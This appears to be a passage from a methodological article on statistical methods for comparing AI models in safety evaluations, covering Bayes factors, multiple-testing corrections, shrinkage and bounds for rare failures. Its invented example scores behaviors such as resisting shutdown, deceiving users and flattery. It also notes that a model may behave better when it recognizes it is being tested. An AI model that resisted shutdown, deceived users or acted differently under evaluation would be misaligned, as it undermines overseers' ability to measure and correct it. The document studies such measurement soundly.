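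Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are becoming more common because good questions about advanced abilities are expensive to write. On a 20-question tool-use benchmark, the approximation gave some confidence intervals that extended below 0 or above 100 percent and others with zero width, which happens whenever a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

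They also measured how often each kind of interval contains the true value, using 80,000 simulated sets of right-or-wrong results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent. The Bayesian interval from a beta distribution and the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula that standard software includes, worked well at every size.

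The results for more complicated tests are harder to dismiss because fewer alternatives are available. When questions came in related groups, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave accurate intervals in small tests. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. The same was true when both AI models answered the same questions.

This comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian methods because, in the main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian intervals assumed. When the prior matches the distribution of the true values, a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at its stated rate, on average. In further tests where the prior was wrong, such as with models that nearly always succeed or fail, the Bayesian intervals were generally at least as accurate as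 the normal approximation, and often more so.

Their simulations covered only right-or-wrong results, so they don't directly test the clustered interval for the invented judge scores. With 40 families, graded scores and a t distribution, that interval is probably close to correct. An interval based on ten scenarios, or one for a difference in flagged rates, is more likely to be inaccurate.

### Bayes factors

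The analyses so far estimate the size of a difference. Some Bayesian statisticians prefer to compare two hypotheses, such as that the difference is inside the ROPE or outside it. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 10 for equivalence means that the data are ten times as likely if the models are practically equivalent as if they are not. Researchers often require a value of at least 3 or 10.

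Liao and colleagues show that a Bayes factor for a ROPE is easy to calculate from the posterior:

Bayes factor = (odds of equivalence after the data) / (odds of equivalence before the data).

The Bayes factor therefore measures how far the data moved the odds, while the ROPE analysis reports where they ended up. These are the results for the invented data with a margin of 0.3 and normal priors centered on zero:

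| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of equivalence before | Probability of equivalence after | Bayes factor for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 55 |

Widening the prior hardly changes the final probability once the prior is wide, but it makes the Bayes factor much larger. With a standard deviation of 5, the alternative to equivalence consists mostly of differences of several points, which predict the data very poorly, so the Bayes factor strongly favors equivalence. Liao and colleagues explain that the final probability is more stable because a wider prior has two effects that nearly cancel: it makes the alternative predict the data worse, but it also makes equivalence less likely before the test.

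A Bayes factor does have the advantage of showing the influence of the informative prior from earlier, which made equivalence look likely before anyone collected data. With that prior, the Bayes factor is only 2.2, so the data contributed very little.

### The dispute over which method is best

Linde and colleagues compared TOST, the HDI rule and Bayes factors in *Decisions about equivalence* (2023). They recommended Bayes factors, mainly because the other two methods rarely detected equivalence in small samples.

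The invented test shows the same pattern. If the two models were identical, TOST would have less than a 20 percent chance of showing equivalence at a margin of 0.3, while a Bayes factor with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 3 would show it about 95 percent of the time. But if the new model were really 0.3 points worse, exactly at the margin, TOST would wrongly show equivalence at most 5 percent of the time and the Bayes factor about 54 percent. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the Bayes factor's error rate would rise to 87 percent.

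Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the methods had different error rates. They repeated the simulations with thresholds adjusted so that every method falsely claimed equivalence equally often when the true difference was exactly at the margin. They used 50 to 500 observations per group and 25,000 simulated data sets for each of 1,836 scenarios. The Bayes factor and the HDI rule then detected equivalence almost exactly as often as the best non-Bayesian test, which is more powerful than TOST in the smallest samples. The choice of prior also stopped mattering.

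To limit false claims to 5 percent, Campbell and Gustafson had to use HDIs containing from 34 to 94 percent of the posterior, and Bayes factor thresholds from 4 to 196. They warn that evaluators who use the usual thresholds should expect a very high rate of false claims from Bayes factors and a rate well below 5 percent from 95 percent HDIs. In the original study, Bayes factor thresholds of 3 and 10 both produced error rates above 60 percent at the narrowest margin.

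Linde and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how people use the methods. They have a point, because researchers rarely calibrate a Bayes factor and simply use a threshold of 3 or 10. But this is also a good reason to worry about those thresholds. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, revisit the comparison and allow for results that support neither conclusion. This matters for safety tests, because a developer who gets an undecided result needs more data, while a result of "not equivalent" suggests that something changed.

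Part of the disagreement is about what a method is supposed to achieve. TOST limits the error rate in the worst case, when the true difference is exactly at the margin. A Bayes factor with a suitable threshold minimizes the average loss from mistakes, provided that true differences follow the prior. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers should first choose which principle to follow, and that simulations can't settle which is better.

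For a release decision, the worst case deserves more weight because the developer has an interest in claiming equivalence and nobody knows how often new models turn out to be slightly worse than the margin allows. An evaluator can still use a Bayesian rule, but should first simulate how often it would clear a model that is worse by exactly the margin. For the invented test at a margin of 0.3, a threshold of 3 would clear such a model far too often, while both ROPE rules with a flat prior would do so less than 5 percent of the time.

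## Testing many behaviors and many models at once

The invented comparison has one score, but developers usually compare models on dozens of behaviors. If each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in F independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95^F. With 30 behaviors and no true change in any of them, that is 79 percent. On average, 1.5 of the 30 would look significant, and half of these false alarms would look like improvements. The developer would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one significant improvement when nothing had improved.

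The number of comparisons grows even faster with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019), Ogle, Peltier and colleagues use the same formula to get a 90 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The formula assumes independent comparisons, but pairs that share a model are related, so the real figure is just over 60 percent. Behaviors are often related too, especially when one judge scores them all from the same transcripts. False alarms then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting any but doesn't change their average number.

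### Families and error rates

A family is the set of comparisons in which someone could have found support for a claim. If a developer would have announced an improvement in any of 30 behaviors, all 30 belong to the family, even if the announcement mentions only one.

Patra and Jha define the two error rates that corrections usually limit. The family-wise error rate is the chance of any false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. A developer who reports 20 improvements while holding the false discovery rate at 5 percent should expect about one to be false. Holding the family-wise error rate at 5 percent is stricter, because it gives at least a 95 percent chance that all 20 are real.

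### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the judge also scored the invented models' 200 responses for seven other behaviors, and every difference has a standard error of 0.160, the same as for the original harm score. The last three columns show the limit each correction sets for each p-value.

| Behavior | New minus old | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
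| Flattery | −0.57 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Deceiving the user | −0.46 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Encouraging delusions | −0.39 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Resisting shutdown | +0.38 | 0.023 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Leaking private data | −0.34 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Favoring itself | −0.33 | 0.046 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Harm (original score) | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
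| Exaggerating its success | +0.08 | 0.62 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six differences are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0063 here. Only flattery has a p-value below that limit. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances, so the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent however the tests are related.

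Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Flattery and deception pass, but delusions fail, so all behaviors with larger p-values fail too.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then accepts that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value. Here the largest is the p-value for resisting shutdown, so four differences count. They include the difference in delusions, even though its p-value is above its own limit. The basic version requires tests that are independent or have a certain kind of positive relationship, and a stricter version covers other cases.

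Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, show the same pattern with real data from a program for premature babies at eight sites. The program's effect was statistically significant at seven sites without correction, six after controlling the false discovery rate, and five with Bonferroni correction.

The choice between Bonferroni and Holm can change which results count as significant in published AI evaluations. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often agents avoided forbidden tool calls under three system prompts in six models. They planned 18 comparisons, one for each pair of prompts in each model. All 18 were significant at 0.05 before correction, and 16 survived Bonferroni with a limit of 0.0028. The other two compared a neutral prompt with one that encouraged tool use, and had p-values of 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.017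 for Kimi K2.5. Holm's method would have kept all 18, because once 16 comparisons have passed, the next p-value only has to be below 0.025 and the last below 0.05.

Dependence between repeated runs was a bigger problem for this study than the number of tests. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every configuration three times but treated the runs as independent, which makes p-values too small. When they kept one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant. That check discards two thirds of the data, so the other three differences may still be real. The 16 also include a change in an unexpected direction. DeepSeek V3.2 avoided forbidden calls more often when the prompt encouraged tool use, mainly because it called fewer tools of any kind.

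### Which claims need a correction

Whether to correct depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | What has to pass | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one behavior | Any of the tests | Family-wise |
| Better on each behavior in a list chosen from the results | Each listed test | Family-wise, or false discovery rate if a few errors are tolerable |
| Better on flattery, named in advance as the main outcome | The flattery test | None |
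| No worse on any behavior | Every non-inferiority test | None |

The subtitle of *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) calls it a "fallacy" to use family-based error rates for conclusions about individual hypotheses. This fits the third row, because testing 29 other behaviors doesn't make a false alarm about flattery more likely. This holds only if the developer named flattery in advance.

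OpenAI's statement that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations belongs in the last row. It needs no correction, for the same reason that TOST needs none. The statement is false only if at least one behavior got worse by at least the margin. To make the statement wrongly, that behavior would have to pass its test by mistake, and requiring the other behaviors to pass too can't make that more likely.

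This claim requires high statistical power on every test. If the new model is truly no worse on any of 30 behaviors and each independent test has an 80 percent chance of showing it, the chance that all 30 pass is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent requires 99.3 percent power on each test, which takes only about 2.7 times as much data per behavior as 80 percent power. With the invented test's variance, a margin of 0.3 and no true difference, that is about 950 prompts per behavior instead of 350. If the new model is 0.1 points safer on every behavior, about 530 are enough.

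Wang applied one Holm correction to seven main comparisons, six tests for a difference and one for non-inferiority. The correction allowed a separate claim about each comparison, even if others had failed. Claiming only that all seven succeeded would have needed no correction. All seven had an adjusted p-value of 0.0007, which is about the lowest possible, because 10,000 random permutations can't give a p-value much below 0.0001 and Holm multiplies the smallest of seven by 7.

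### How a correction can hide a regression

In the invented list, the new model resists shutdown 0.38 points more than the old one. This regression is significant when tested alone, but not after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. It remains significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but a developer could change that by adding 22 behaviors that neither model ever shows, which would lower the p-value threshold for this regression from 0.025 to 0.0067.

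*A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) discusses the same problem using a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colors of jelly bean for a link to acne. A p-value of 0.003 for one color would be quite encouraging evidence, and testing the other colors doesn't change the data on that color, but the result would miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

Corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. If a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a certain regression at the usual threshold, a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests lowers that chance to about 37 percent. This trade-off is reasonable when a developer is looking for improvements to announce. It is harder to justify when the developer is looking for regressions, because a missed regression can harm users, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

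The evaluator can avoid much of this trade-off by screening all behaviors with a lenient threshold, then retesting the flagged ones on fresh data. Suppose 3 of 30 behaviors got worse, and each behavior has its own prompts and the 80 percent power described above. Flagging every behavior with a one-sided p-value below 0.10 would catch a real regression 94 percent of the time and raise about three false alarms. The evaluator then retests the six or so flagged behaviors with twice as many prompts per behavior, written from new scenarios, and applies a Bonferroni correction for six tests. A real regression gets through both stages about 88 percent of the time. Using the same total number of prompts in one round, with a correction for 30 one-sided tests, would detect it only about 65 percent of the time.

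### Why the largest changes are exaggerated

Fresh data also give a less biased estimate of the size of a change. A behavior can have the largest measured change among 30 behaviors because its true change is large, because chance inflated the estimate, or both. So estimates for behaviors picked this way are too large on average. With a standard error of 0.160 and no true change in any of 30 independent behaviors, the largest apparent improvement would average 0.33 points, which is more than the stricter of the two margins in the invented example.

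Choosing only significant results has a similar effect. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials, which estimated that 95 percent intervals from trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05 contain the true effect only about 90 percent of the time. The problem is worst in small tests, because their standard errors are large and only a large difference reaches significance.

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. It also affects model rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies it in simulated leaderboards by comparing the winner's raw and adjusted scores with its true ability. The simulations include gaps of 0.5 and 10 percentage points between models. Luck has much more influence on which model comes first when the gap is small.

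### Shrinking the estimates

A multilevel model can reduce this exaggeration by partially pooling behaviors, as with prompt families. It assumes the true differences across behaviors come from one distribution, usually a normal one. It then shrinks each estimate toward the average, leaving a fraction τ²/(τ² + SE²) of the original distance, where τ² is the variance of the true differences.

The eight invented differences have an average of −0.23 and a variance of 0.098. Sampling error accounts for 0.160², or 0.026, of that variance, which leaves about 0.072 for τ². Each estimate therefore keeps 0.072/0.098, or 74 percent, of its distance from the average. The estimated improvement in flattery shrinks from −0.57 to −0.48. If the assumption about the distribution is right, such estimates are correct on average even for behaviors picked because they changed most.

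But the estimated increase in resistance to shutdown shrinks too, from +0.38 to +0.22, because the other behaviors mostly improved. Its 95 percent interval was +0.06 to +0.70 and is now roughly −0.05 to +0.50. The probability that the new model is worse by more than 0.3 falls from 0.69 with a flat prior to 0.29. This adjustment is sensible only if less flattery is evidence about resistance to shutdown, which it probably isn't if the developer trained the new model specifically to flatter less.

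### Whether multilevel models make corrections unnecessary

Gelman and colleagues (2012) argue that with a good multilevel model the problem of multiple comparisons "can disappear entirely". They reject the usual null hypothesis of no difference because true differences are hardly ever exactly zero. They worry instead about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. Corrections for multiple comparisons widen the intervals but leave exaggerated estimates unchanged, while a multilevel model moves the estimates closer together. This multiplies the z-score for a comparison between two groups (the difference divided by its standard error) by √[τ²/(τ² + SE²)], so fewer comparisons reach significance. Here τ² is the variance of the true group effects and SE is the standard error of each group's estimate.

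They tested this in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The simulated true effects differed only slightly between schools. Across the 28 pairs of schools, the ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47 percent of 1,000 simulations, while the multilevel model did so in 5 percent. Of the significant differences, 63 percent had the right direction in the ordinary analysis and 89 percent in the multilevel one. When the true effects varied twice as much, the percentages with the right direction rose to 86 and 96.

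Luettgau and colleagues repeat the claim for AI evaluations, saying that their software, HiBayES, needs no adjustment because a single statistical model estimates all parameters simultaneously. But the protection against false alarms comes from pulling the estimates toward the average, which relies on the assumption that the behaviors are alike. Simultaneous estimation is not enough, because a single model with a separate flat prior for every behavior would give the same estimates as separate analyses, and just as many false alarms.

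Ogle and colleagues simulated 201,600 data sets in 2,016 scenarios to test how well the pull in a multilevel model protects against false alarms. The data sets had 5, 10 or 20 groups, some of which had identical true averages. The family-wise error rate exceeded 5 percent in about 73 percent of the scenarios, but the multilevel structure never raised this rate and often made it much lower.

Errors were most common when the pull was weak, the groups were of unequal size or there were many groups. Ogle and colleagues measure the pull with an index from 0 (none) to 1 (all groups get the same estimate), and suggest that corrections are unnecessary above about 0.65. The invented example would score roughly 0.26, because its estimates move 26 percent of the way to the average. The pull is weak whenever true differences vary a lot compared with the standard error, as they do in large tests. Analyzing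 a behavior that didn't change together with others that did then gives almost no protection against wrongly concluding that it changed.

The 73 percent depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to simulate, and their error rate counts only differences of exactly zero, which Gelman and colleagues consider unrealistic. But supporters of the claim also acknowledge its limits. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a post on Gelman's blog, explains that Bayesian results are reliable on average only if true effects follow the prior, and that flat priors consistently do badly. In the eight schools simulations, the true effects followed the normal distribution that the model assumed.

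Behaviors are also harder to model together than schools. Gelman and colleagues say that multilevel models suit their main examples because every group's estimate measures the same thing. They expect a suitable model for outcomes from "several disparate domains" to take more work. An evaluator could put scores on a common scale, group related behaviors such as several kinds of deception, and give each group its own average. A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution would also shrink a single exceptional regression less. Until someone has tested such a model on regressions of known size, it seems safer to use shrunk scores to estimate the size of improvements and unshrunk scores to screen for regressions.

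### Comparisons that readers don't see

Multiple-comparison corrections and multilevel models account only for the comparisons that evaluators include. Evaluators also choose among judges, cutoffs, model versions and subgroups of prompts. With three judges, four cutoffs and five subgroups, they could run the same comparison in 60 ways and might report only one of the results.

Gelman and colleagues describe a study that reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The study compared parents in the top category of a five-point attractiveness scale with those in the other four. The researcher could have put the cutoff elsewhere or used other waves of the survey, which gives about 20 possible comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

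Developers can create the same problem when they choose a checkpoint, one of the versions of a model saved during training. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally safe and the developer releases the one with the lowest score on the invented test. If randomness in the responses and the judge again accounts for 40 percent of the variance of the paired differences, the chosen checkpoint would score about 0.08 points too low on average, which is 40 percent of the reported improvement of 0.20. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new scenarios would remove this bias.

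Studying several factors at once also adds tests quickly. An analysis of how scores depend on the model, the system prompt and the language includes seven tests, one for each factor and one for each combination of factors. If there are no true effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent significance threshold is 30 percent. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) checked the 2010 volumes of six psychology journals and found that researchers almost never corrected for this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges, inspected 22 subgroups without correction but disclosed this, so readers can discount its subgroup results.

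The choice of judge can matter more than all the other choices. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of a judge's instructions, and changing the wording alone moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching the judge model changed how lenient the verdicts were by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy rarely changed much. These figures don't show how much a comparison between two models would change, because a judge that is equally harsh on both may leave the difference between them intact.

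In the clinical study *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt that tells models to list missing evidence and not to give a firm diagnosis without enough information. Across four models and 1,200 pairs of responses, the share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3 to 24.7 percent. Afrasyab ran 13 tests: one overall, four for the models, three for the data sets and five for the ways of altering the questions. With either the Holm or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, every result was significant except the one for cases with complete information, which had a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.16. The interval for those cases, from a 1.8-point rise to a 15.2-point fall, already included zero, so the corrections changed no conclusion.

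Changing the judge had a much larger effect. The overall reduction was 24.7 points when the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the responses, and 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same ones. In a separate test with contradictory evidence, the prompt seemed to make Gemini 3.5 Flash worse according to one judge and better according to the other. Two physicians reviewed a sample of answers that only the main judge had called unsafe, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could assess. Correcting for 13 tests could not have revealed how much the result depended on the judge. Afrasyab had named the main judge in advance and published both results, so readers can see that the direction of the overall effect is much more certain than its size.

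## Comparing models when the harmful behavior is rare

Tests of the most dangerous behaviors often find no failures in either model, but the models can still differ greatly in how often they fail in use. OpenAI tests its models for extremist content with prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had an unsafe rate of 0.0 percent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also reports rates from real ChatGPT conversations, where extremist responses rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also both scored 0.0 percent on the test, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

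The first increase is very imprecise. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 can't represent more than one or two responses. The second increase is more precise because it is based on roughly 30 extremist responses from GPT-5.4.

### What zero failures rule out

If a model fails on a share p of all possible prompts, its chance of passing n unrelated prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

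(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model has zero failures on them, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 prompts. With the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use, 95 percent of the posterior also lies below 0.57 percent.

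In the invented data, neither model gave a response that scored 10. With 200 prompts, the upper bound on each model's rate of such responses is 1.5 percent. If one model gave them once in 100 prompts on average and the other once in 10,000, the first would still have a 13 percent chance of giving none in the test.

The bound covers only failures that the judge recognizes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If a judge misses half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles. The bound is also higher when prompts are related, and a test without failures can't show how alike failures are within a family of prompts.

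When one model has no failures and the other has several, the usual interval for the risk ratio can't be calculated, but *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that such data can still be clear evidence of a difference. In the invented example, the old model had six flagged responses at a cutoff of 8 and the new one had none. If both models were equally likely to fail and the failures were independent, the chance that all six came from the old model would be 1 in 64. The 95 percent upper bound on the ratio of the new model's risk to the old one's is about 0.65.

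When both models have zero failures, the ratio of their failure rates is undefined. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* describes reporting only the absolute difference as a common recommendation, but absolute differences also have a problem at low rates.

### Percentage points or ratios

If the equivalence margin is set in percentage points, two rates that are both below it always count as equivalent, because they can't differ by more than the margin. Suppose the old model fails on 1 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 10. The difference is 0.9 points, with a 90 percent interval of about 0.4 to 1.4. The models pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, although the new one failed ten times as often.

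If the old model's rate is p, a margin of Δ allows the new model's rate to be up to 1 + Δ/p times the old rate. With a 1-point margin, the new rate can be up to 1.1 times the old rate when the old rate is 10 percent, 2 times when it is 1 percent, and 11 times when it is 0.1 percent. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the corresponding formula for odds ratios.

In medical trials, an absolute margin can become too lenient when patients turn out healthier than expected. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024) converted the absolute margins of 45 heart trials into ratios and applied them to the observed event rates. Of 42 claims of non-inferiority, 10 failed under the converted margins, and none of the 10 came with a warning in the conclusions of the trial's own paper. In one trial, 25 percent of control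 patients were expected to have the outcome, and the margin was 15 percentage points. Only 4.8 percent had it, so the margin allowed a fourfold increase.

A ratio margin avoids this problem but needs far more data. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) describes an antibiotic trial with an expected failure rate of 5 percent and a highest acceptable rate of 10 percent. The trial needs 400 patients per group if the margin is a difference of 5 percentage points, and 832 if it is a doubling of the failure rate. The choice of margin can also change the conclusion. If 24 patients fail on the new treatment and 20 on the control, the new treatment passes with the difference margin but not with the ratio margin.

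For a ratio margin R, when both models fail at the same rate p, the number of prompts per model is approximately

n = 2(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / [p × (ln R)²],

for 80 percent power and a one-sided 5 percent error rate. This table compares a doubling with a margin of 1 point, treating the two models' failures as unrelated. In the last two rows, the middle column gives the number needed to show that the new model's own rate is below 1 percent, which is enough to rule out a rise of 1 point.

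| True failure rate of both models | Prompts per model to rule out a rise of 1 point | Prompts per model to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,900 | 490 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 470 | 26,000 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 260,000 |

The last column always corresponds to about 25 failures per model. The precision of a ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures, and collecting them at low rates takes very many prompts.

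White and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the highest acceptable rate depends on the rate in the control group. In their example, the highest acceptable rate is 4 percent when the control rate is 1 percent, 10 percent when it is 5 percent, and 16 percent when it is 9 percent. AI developers could publish a similar schedule before a test, though for dangerous behaviors they would have to extend it to much lower rates.

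### How much a clean result should change our minds

Kaur calculates how strongly a test without failures supports one hypothesis about a model over another. Under the first hypothesis the model fails at an unacceptable rate p, and under the second at an acceptable rate, here p/2. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Like a Bayes factor, Λ multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 percent, Λ is 0.07, so even odds become about 1 to 14, and a probability of 50 percent falls to about 7 percent. With a p of 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77, and a probability of 50 percent falls only to 44 percent.

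When the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent, one failure in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than no failures, and it multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 1.54. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13 percent. Above about 0.27 percent, one failure favors the acceptable rate, because the unacceptable rate would usually have produced more failures.

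These are the numbers of prompts that Kaur calculates for a clean result to reach several standards:

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unacceptable rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model failing at rate p passes less than 5 percent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
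| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If nobody can run more than N independent prompts, even a test with no failures can't meet the chosen standard when the failure rate is below about −2 ln(τ)/N, where τ is the required likelihood ratio. With 100,000 prompts and a standard of halving the odds (τ = 0.5), that rate is 1.4 failures per 100,000. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and a limit that high would lower the rate to about 2 per million. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the rate, because nobody has measured how often these failures occur well enough.

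The required likelihood ratio can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ × Λ, so the clean result has to satisfy

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀).

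If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the initial odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or less. The last row of the table gives the number of prompts needed, which is manageable at a rate of 1 percent but very hard to reach at 0.01 percent.

The rule makes the disagreement explicit, but a developer confident enough to put the initial odds at 1 to 100 needs no test at all. People who don't gain from the release should therefore set the odds, as with the margin. A cost ratio of 100 is also hard to justify when the unacceptable rate is only twice the acceptable one, and so presumably causes only about twice as much harm. Comparing an unacceptable rate of 1 percent with an acceptable rate of 0.01 percent would make more sense, and would take about 460 prompts instead of 915.

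### Why comparing two models is harder than bounding one

Kaur also calculated whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Their power ranges from 14.9 percent for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3 percent for one of 2,100, and AdvBench has 22.6 percent. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. Half of the suites are large enough to detect a halving from 8 percent.

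Comparing two models means detecting a gap between two noisy counts. With 3,679 prompts, the models would fail about 37 and 18 times on average. The gap of 18 typically varies by about 7 from test to test, so it is detectable, but not by a wide margin. Showing that one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit takes fewer responses because only one count is noisy. If a model's true rate is 0.5 percent, an evaluator needs about 2,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 1 percent, while the comparison needs more than 7,000 responses in total. Pairing responses by prompt makes the comparison easier if the models fail on the same prompts. In the best case, where the new model fails only where the old one did, about 1,300 prompts would be enough.

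Makers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the research organization RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is another application of the rule of three. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles, but objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

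### What the calculations assume

Kaur's most important assumption is that the trials are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 percent of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three samples, and the failures were concentrated in a few prompts. Seeing no failures on a set of similar prompts is therefore weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

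The power figures also depend on assumed failure rates, which Kaur took from a few published estimates. Kaur expects the broad conclusions at 1 and 0.01 percent to hold, but not the exact percentages. In these calculations, the suites differ only in their number of prompts, although one measures excessive refusals and another uses multiple-choice questions.

Even a perfect calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks. Finding no harmful behavior is also weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test and behaves better during it.

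### Near misses

Graded scores can provide evidence when severe failures are too rare to count. Borderline responses are more common, so if a judge flags them too, the comparison requires fewer prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a different graded signal, the probability that a model gives a particular harmful output. It extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a test to estimate the highest ones likely among many more requests.

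Both approaches assume that a model with more near misses will also produce more severely harmful responses. In the invented data, they would have favored the wrong model, because the new model had more responses scoring 6 or above (21 against 14) but fewer scoring 8 or above (0 against 6). An evaluator should check the assumption on a behavior common enough to measure at both levels of severity.

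### Sampling the rare responses

Repeated sampling can find failures that a single response misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

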